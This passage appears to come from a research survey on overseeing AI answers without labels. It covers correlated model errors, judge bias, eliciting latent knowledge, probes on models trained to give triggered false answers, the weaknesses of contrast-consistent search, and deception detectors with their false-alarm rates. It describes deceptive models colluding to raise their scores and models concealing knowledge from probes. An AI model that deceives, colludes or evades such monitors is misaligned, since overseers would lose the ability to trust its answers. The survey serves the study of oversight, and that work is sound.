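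The results also depend on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which includes questions like the bridge's opening date. The scores are also vulnerable to collusion. In groups of four that included an expert with 7 billion weights, deception lowered a participant's score when only one participant was deceptive, but raised it when two or more were. A much smaller expert was more resistant to collusion.

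Even if peer prediction worked perfectly, it would reward a system for reporting what it believes, whether or not it is true. If every system believes that the bridge opened in 1913, then "1913" is the answer that best predicts the others.

### Subtracting a shared source

People paid to annotate data online can now copy their answers from a chatbot. Copied answers agree with each other, so ordinary peer prediction would reward them. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) counters this by having the employer obtain a chatbot's answers too.

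Their method compares workers' answers to questions on which the employer's chatbot gave the same answer. A worker gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on one such question, and loses a point if the same answer matches the colleague's answer to a different one. Suppose workers label comments as toxic or harmless, and a colleague agrees with the chatbot on 70 per cent of the comments it calls toxic. A worker who copies the chatbot then matches the colleague 70 per cent of the time, whether their answers are for the same comment or different ones, and so scores zero on average. An honest worker who also calls 70 per cent of these comments toxic might match the colleague 80 per cent of the time on the same comment but only 58 per cent on different ones, for an average score of 0.22.

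The method can catch every way of cheating only if copied answers are unrelated to each other once the employer's chatbot is taken into account. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models and found that this condition usually failed. When worker and employer used the same model, honest answers were more closely related than copied ones. This weaker condition is enough to catch workers who copy or guess on some questions, but not those who work out an answer and then blend it with the chatbot's. In simulations with mixed crowds, the method was more robust than the alternatives.

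### How often models make the same mistake

An overseer comparing AI systems can rarely inspect what they have in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

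Some of this agreement would occur even without shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If two models independently chose among three wrong options with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, they would agree 46 per cent of the time. But Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture, which the wording of the questions cannot explain. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

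Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often the two models would agree if they had the same accuracies but answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would be expected to agree on about 65 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, κ is 0.28. The full version of κ uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

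Among 130 models, similarity as measured by κ rose with capability. AI judges also tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the model being judged. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent.

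*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that, of more than 12,000 exam questions, there were 160 that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these, but where it is right, no method based on agreement could detect the error. These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may differ for current ones.

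### What shared training does to the estimates

Like copying, shared training can make the best system look like the worst. Suppose five systems answer 1,000 yes/no questions. Four learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages, and those misconceptions give the wrong answer to 100 questions. Each of the four also gives the opposite of the answer it learned on a random 5 per cent of all the questions. The fifth learned from other sources and answers a random 10 per cent wrongly.

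| | True accuracy | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four similar systems | 86% | 95% |
| The independent system | 90% | 82% |

The method treats the misconceptions as the truth. When the fifth system contradicts the other four, it is right half of the time, but the method gives odds of about 29,000 to one against it. The warnings therefore flag correct answers from an independent system. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem, because the pattern of agreement is exactly what five independent sources with the estimated accuracies would produce. The fourth-source test described earlier for copying would not reveal it either.

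### Modelling dependence and choosing diverse systems

Some shared influences can be detected in the judges' scores. If several judges favour long answers, and some do so more than others, their scores will move together in a way that quality alone cannot explain. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate quality from other influences without labels. It splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into two parts, one for direct links between particular judges and one for hidden factors that affect many of them. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced errors by up to 26.8 per cent compared with existing methods.

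The program still has to identify which hidden factor is quality. By default it picks the strongest, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that choice might be wrong. In the example with five systems, the misconceptions and the truth have merged into a single factor, so there is no second factor to find.

Kohli found little benefit in choosing systems from different developers. Judges from the same developer had an average error correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers.

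Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real increase in diversity may help only slightly. If two systems wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have the correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two systems each have an error rate of 20 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 88 of 1,000 false claims, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this number to 72, while keeping the correlation at 0.3 and lowering both error rates to 15 per cent reduces it to 61. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read 15 models' verdicts from the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false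 claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

Another method, "surprisingly popular" voting, can find the right answer even when only a few people know it. It chooses the answer that gets more votes than one would predict from the voters' own answers. This doesn't seem to work for language models. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested several such methods with four models on 871 code-review items, and all of them scored about one point below a majority vote.

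### Contradictions and verified answers

Contradictions in a system's answers can also reveal errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11 per cent were. But the test cannot detect a consistent mistake. Two systems that wrongly date the bridge's opening to 1913 will pass the test by accepting that it opened before 1920 and rejecting that it opened in 1920 or later.

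Verifying a few answers is more powerful, particularly if the overseer chooses them well. Checking 20 of the disputes between the fifth system and the other four would show that the fifth is right in about ten, which would be practically impossible if the method's odds of 29,000 to one were correct. The overseer should sample unanimous answers separately, because checking disputes cannot reveal a mistake that every system makes. On Kohli's MNLI items, 50 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts would contain four or five errors on average, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent.

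The overseer can then use the labels to pick the most accurate judges or to correct the whole panel's stated confidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that correcting the whole panel is usually better. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each pair of judge and model, since a judge's leniency depends on how similar the two are.

These corrections carry over to questions that nobody can check only if the systems share no more misconceptions there.

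## Using a model's own estimate to flag false or deceptive answers

Comparing AI systems from the outside fails when they share a misconception, but an overseer who can see a model's activations has another option. If the model estimates how reliable a text's source is, the overseer could try to read that estimate when the text is an AI system's answer. The procedure would have three steps:

1. Fit a probe that predicts the reliability of a text's source from the activations of a model processing the text.
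2. Test the probe on other sources, whose accuracy researchers have measured by checking their claims.
3. Apply the probe to AI-written answers, and send those with the lowest estimates to an expert.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure. The research proposal *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, by Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, comes closest. It suggests having a model write as North Korean state news, then training a probe to find what is true according to that source. The aim was to learn what an imitated character's beliefs look like inside a model, so that researchers would not mistake them for the model's own. The probe would detect what a source believes, whereas the procedure above requires an estimate of how often the source is right.

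The procedure works only if four conditions hold:

- The model has an estimate to read. The best evidence comes from news outlets, where activations contain an assessment that affects how a model rates each outlet.
- The estimate follows accuracy and not human opinion. Well-known newspapers are a poor test of this, because their reputation and accuracy mostly coincide.
- The estimate also applies to AI-written text, including the model's own.
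- The estimate survives further training, including any training that rewards answers the probe approves of.

An AI-written answer has no obvious source. If the source is the AI system as a whole, all its answers get the same estimate, which can't distinguish the false ones. If it is the kind of author the wording suggests, a fluent system can write every answer in the style of an encyclopedia. The most useful estimate would be for the training documents behind the answer, such as the rumour forum behind "1913". But in Krasheninnikov's experiment with marked definitions, a linear probe could not find the source marker in the activations while the model was answering.

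The overseer must also choose which model to probe. The model that wrote the answer may hold information that the text leaves out, but training may have taught it to hide that information. A second model has access only to the finished answer.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with an imaginary AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Plans that let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or that tamper with the camera, also look good on camera.

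The predictor must have predicted the tampering to forecast the tampered picture correctly, so it has the information the owner needs. Christiano and colleagues want to extract the model's knowledge about whether its sensors are reliable, so the camera is a source in much the same sense as a newspaper. They do not want to rely on adding more cameras, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fool them all.

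The starting point is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for simple situations, so the training uses only those. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training: a direct translator, which converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

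The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers whenever people understand what happened, so the training loss cannot distinguish them. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training examples, the direct translator's answers differ from the labels 100 times, while the simulator's always match. If a theft is clever enough to fool a person watching the video, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

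Such mistakes are likely when the task is hard. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* addresses the problem of evaluators forming false beliefs about what an AI system has done, which makes their feedback unreliable. It proposes modeling those beliefs to interpret the feedback, and analyses when this still leaves ambiguity.

A reliability probe fitted to expert ratings of newspapers can go wrong in the same way, by reading the model's prediction of what an expert would think instead of its estimate of accuracy. The two differ when an AI answer is polished and well argued but false, which is the kind an overseer most needs to catch.

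### Reading the right answer behind a wrong one

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether a probe can find the truth while a model gives false answers. They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 in total. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For example, when checking addition in a "Bob" prompt, the model accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high.

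The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, a measure called AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then calculated

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about three quarters of the gap.

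Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while some in later layers followed whatever the model was about to output. An overseer who chose a late layer might therefore mistake Bob's answer for the model's knowledge.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of false answers. It records the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far new scores depart from that pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Detection was weaker on the few datasets where Bob's behaviour differed little from Alice's, which suggests that the detector responded to the behaviour and not just to the name.

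These results are good evidence that a model can keep knowledge it has learned not to report. But the test was easy in some respects. Bob's errors follow simple rules, and nothing in the training rewarded the models for hiding the truth from a probe. The researchers also taught most of the models the two characters by training only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the share that the best method recovered fell from 76 to 69 per cent.

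### Searching for truth without labels

The probes for Alice and Bob learned from correct answers, which an overseer may not have. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to manage without them by using logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version, and training minimises

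[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Before training, the method subtracts each version's average activations so that the probe doesn't just detect the words "yes" and "no".

Across ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82 per cent. This encouraging result depends on that one model, because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the others.

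CCS sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, an ambiguity it shares with the Dawid–Skene model. Its evaluation used whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups was more accurate.

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS formula perfectly. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the formula would then be zero for every question, so this probe would score as well as one that gets every answer right. Which probe training finds depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

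They showed that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than chance on the reviews, and often detected the random word instead. When the prompts included an invented expert's opinion of each review, the probes followed that opinion.

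In a subtler test, the prompts described a character who identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors about companies and were accurate on everything else. This result is more worrying for oversight because an overseer who checked such a probe only on other topics would miss the errors.

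Mallen and colleagues found a related weakness in CCS. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when they fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's. CCS is attractive mainly because it can use unlabelled data, but in this experiment the unlabelled data made it worse.

Consistency helps even less in finding reliability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, but a source such as a newspaper has no negation to provide a similar constraint. The first step of the reliability procedure therefore needs sources with measured accuracy, or some other constraint that nobody has yet tested inside a model.

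### Newer methods under harder conditions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels can work as well as fine-tuning on correct ones when the training set is small. The method fails when the intended concept is not already salient to the model. For example, it did no better than guessing in a test where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun.

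In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are too easy. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled questions on Llama 3.1 models under three harder conditions.

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a distracting statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. Most lost less than 5 points when the distraction was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of grammatical tense. The researchers suggest that a person's opinion is more prominent to the model than these other features.

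Political leaning was a stronger distraction. When asked whether statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A reliability probe trained on news outlets could easily make the same mistake, especially since models tend to reject reliable right-leaning outlets.

Another condition was imbalanced training data, since an overseer looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples to learn from. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were harmless, no method that used them scored above 0.75 AUROC. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

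The last condition mixed mathematics with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method would score the value judgments in the middle, but all the methods gave them scores about as confident as those for the mathematics.

Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled questions to CCS, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures can go unnoticed. People need these methods most where they have no correct answers to check against, so they may not find out that a method has stopped working until it causes serious harm.

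### Probes for deception

A truth probe is meant to detect statements that the model represents as false. A deception probe has a narrower target, strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. Both kinds of probe may miss an honest mistake, because it isn't deceptive and the model usually doesn't represent it as false.

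Some early results on concealment are positive. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it, then recovered the word both from the model's outputs alone and from its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report information the model has, on the theory that the persona can use the model's internal states directly.

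Several studies have trained probes specifically to detect deception, but the probes' scores are hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception, and that this holds it back more than a shortage of detectors does. They identify three ways a label can be wrong.

*The behaviour may be a reflex.* A stick insect misleads predators without intending to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding to a trigger, and so may the models with Bob. A detector that works on such models may not work on a model that plans to deceive.

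*The model may be playing a part.* In one test, the prompt makes the model a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Studies by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and by Parrack and colleagues tested their detectors on a trading bot with an elaborate invented role, so the model may have been playing a part there too.

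Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity. If so, a researcher who labelled its claims to be Qwen as lies would be training a probe on sincere answers.

Smith and colleagues also examine some workarounds, which they consider useful but insufficient. Researchers can take their labels from a model's written reasoning when it states an intention to deceive, but a detector trained this way may only recognise the written intention, and so fail on a model that leaves it out. Targeting any statement the model believes to be false avoids the question of motive, but researchers must still establish what the model believes. Fine-tuning a known belief into the model has the same difficulty, because researchers must then check whether the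 model adopted it.

Even a probe trained on perfect labels can generalise only if different lies have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that looks up its replies in a huge table. Some of the replies may be deceptive, but nothing in the table's structure would distinguish them from the honest ones. Language models are not lookup tables, but researchers do not yet know whether all their lies share a mechanism.

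In its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether lie detectors find what the model believes or what it thinks the user believes, which is the human simulator problem again (UK AISI, *Interpretability*). It also asks how much detectors weaken when developers train models against them, and whether methods that work on weaker models will work on stronger ones.

### Rare lies and false alarms

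Suppose a deception detector does work, catching 90 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers divide as follows:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged answers | 90 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, or about 8 per cent, are deceptive. The detector would therefore be a poor basis for shutting a system down automatically. It is still valuable to an expert with time to check all 1,089 answers, because the same number chosen at random would include only about one that was deceptive.

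For most flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.09 per cent. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in testing, a researcher would need about 3,300 honest test answers to be 95 per cent confident that it met this standard. Those answers would also have to resemble the ones the system gives in use.

A reliability estimate gives no warning of a rare lie, and it hardly changes once someone catches the lie. Suppose a source answers 999 questions honestly and lies on the next, when the answer matters. Before the lie, the rule used earlier for the river forecasters puts its accuracy at 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. After the lie, its record is 999 out of 1,000, also 99.9 per cent. An overseer who relied on this figure would keep trusting the source.

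Separate estimates for each topic would not solve this problem if the source has never before had a reason to lie, but an estimate that took motives into account might. For example, a buyer discounts a dealer's praise for a car the dealer is selling, even if nobody has ever caught the dealer in a lie. It is unclear whether models do anything similar, since the small models in the experiment with dogs and professors did not discount even a source that the prompt called malicious.

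### What a reliability estimate would add

A reliability estimate could be most useful for catching honest errors. If a model learned the bridge's date only from the rumour forum, it may represent "1913" as true and have no intention to mislead. In that case, neither a truth probe nor a deception probe would flag the answer. The only internal sign that it might be wrong would be a trace of the forum's poor record. Penman's Goggles experiment suggests that training can create such a trace, since the model often mentioned a claim's supposed origin when rejecting the claim.

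The estimate could also help an overseer interpret a truth probe. Suppose the probe gives a reading that is four times as likely for a false answer as for a true one. If answers from this kind of source are right 95 per cent of the time, an answer with that reading has a 17 per cent chance of being false. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 73 per cent. The overseer would then have reason to check the first answer quickly and reject the second.

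This calculation assumes that the two signals' errors are independent. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method for reading a model's knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources of information, as long as its errors are not correlated with the errors in those sources. Two probes on the same activations may not meet this condition, because both could respond to an informal style or a political topic.

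The earlier figures show how much depends on this. Suppose the overseer keeps only those of the detector's 1,089 flags that a reliability probe also finds suspicious:

| How the reliability probe behaves on flagged answers | Deceptive answers kept | Honest answers kept | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects 60% of deceptive and 10% of honest ones | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| Suspects 60% of deceptive and 50% of honest ones, because it shares the detector's mistakes | 54 | 500 | 10% |
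| Suspects 10% of both, because the liar has a good record | 9 | 100 | 8% |

In the last case, the second probe makes the flags no more accurate and discards nine tenths of the deceptive answers the detector had caught. The overseer should therefore not let a high reliability estimate cancel a deception warning. It would be safer to use the estimate separately, to look for honest errors.

Researchers could test the whole procedure by extending the experiment with Alice and Bob. They would first fit a reliability probe to human sources with measured accuracy, then fine-tune a model to write as four characters, two who answer accurately and two who make systematic errors. As in the proposed experiment with invented outlets, other documents would praise one accurate and one inaccurate character and criticise the other two, to separate accuracy from reputation.

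The researchers would also need false answers that the model internally treats as true, which they could create by training it on an inaccurate source. They could then rank 1,000 answers from most to least suspicious, once with a truth probe alone and once with both the truth and reliability probes, and compare how many of these false answers an expert finds in the top 50 of each ranking. Finally, they would train the model to give answers that the reliability probe scores highly, and repeat the comparison. If the scores rose while the answers stayed false, the estimate would not meet the condition that it stay accurate after training.
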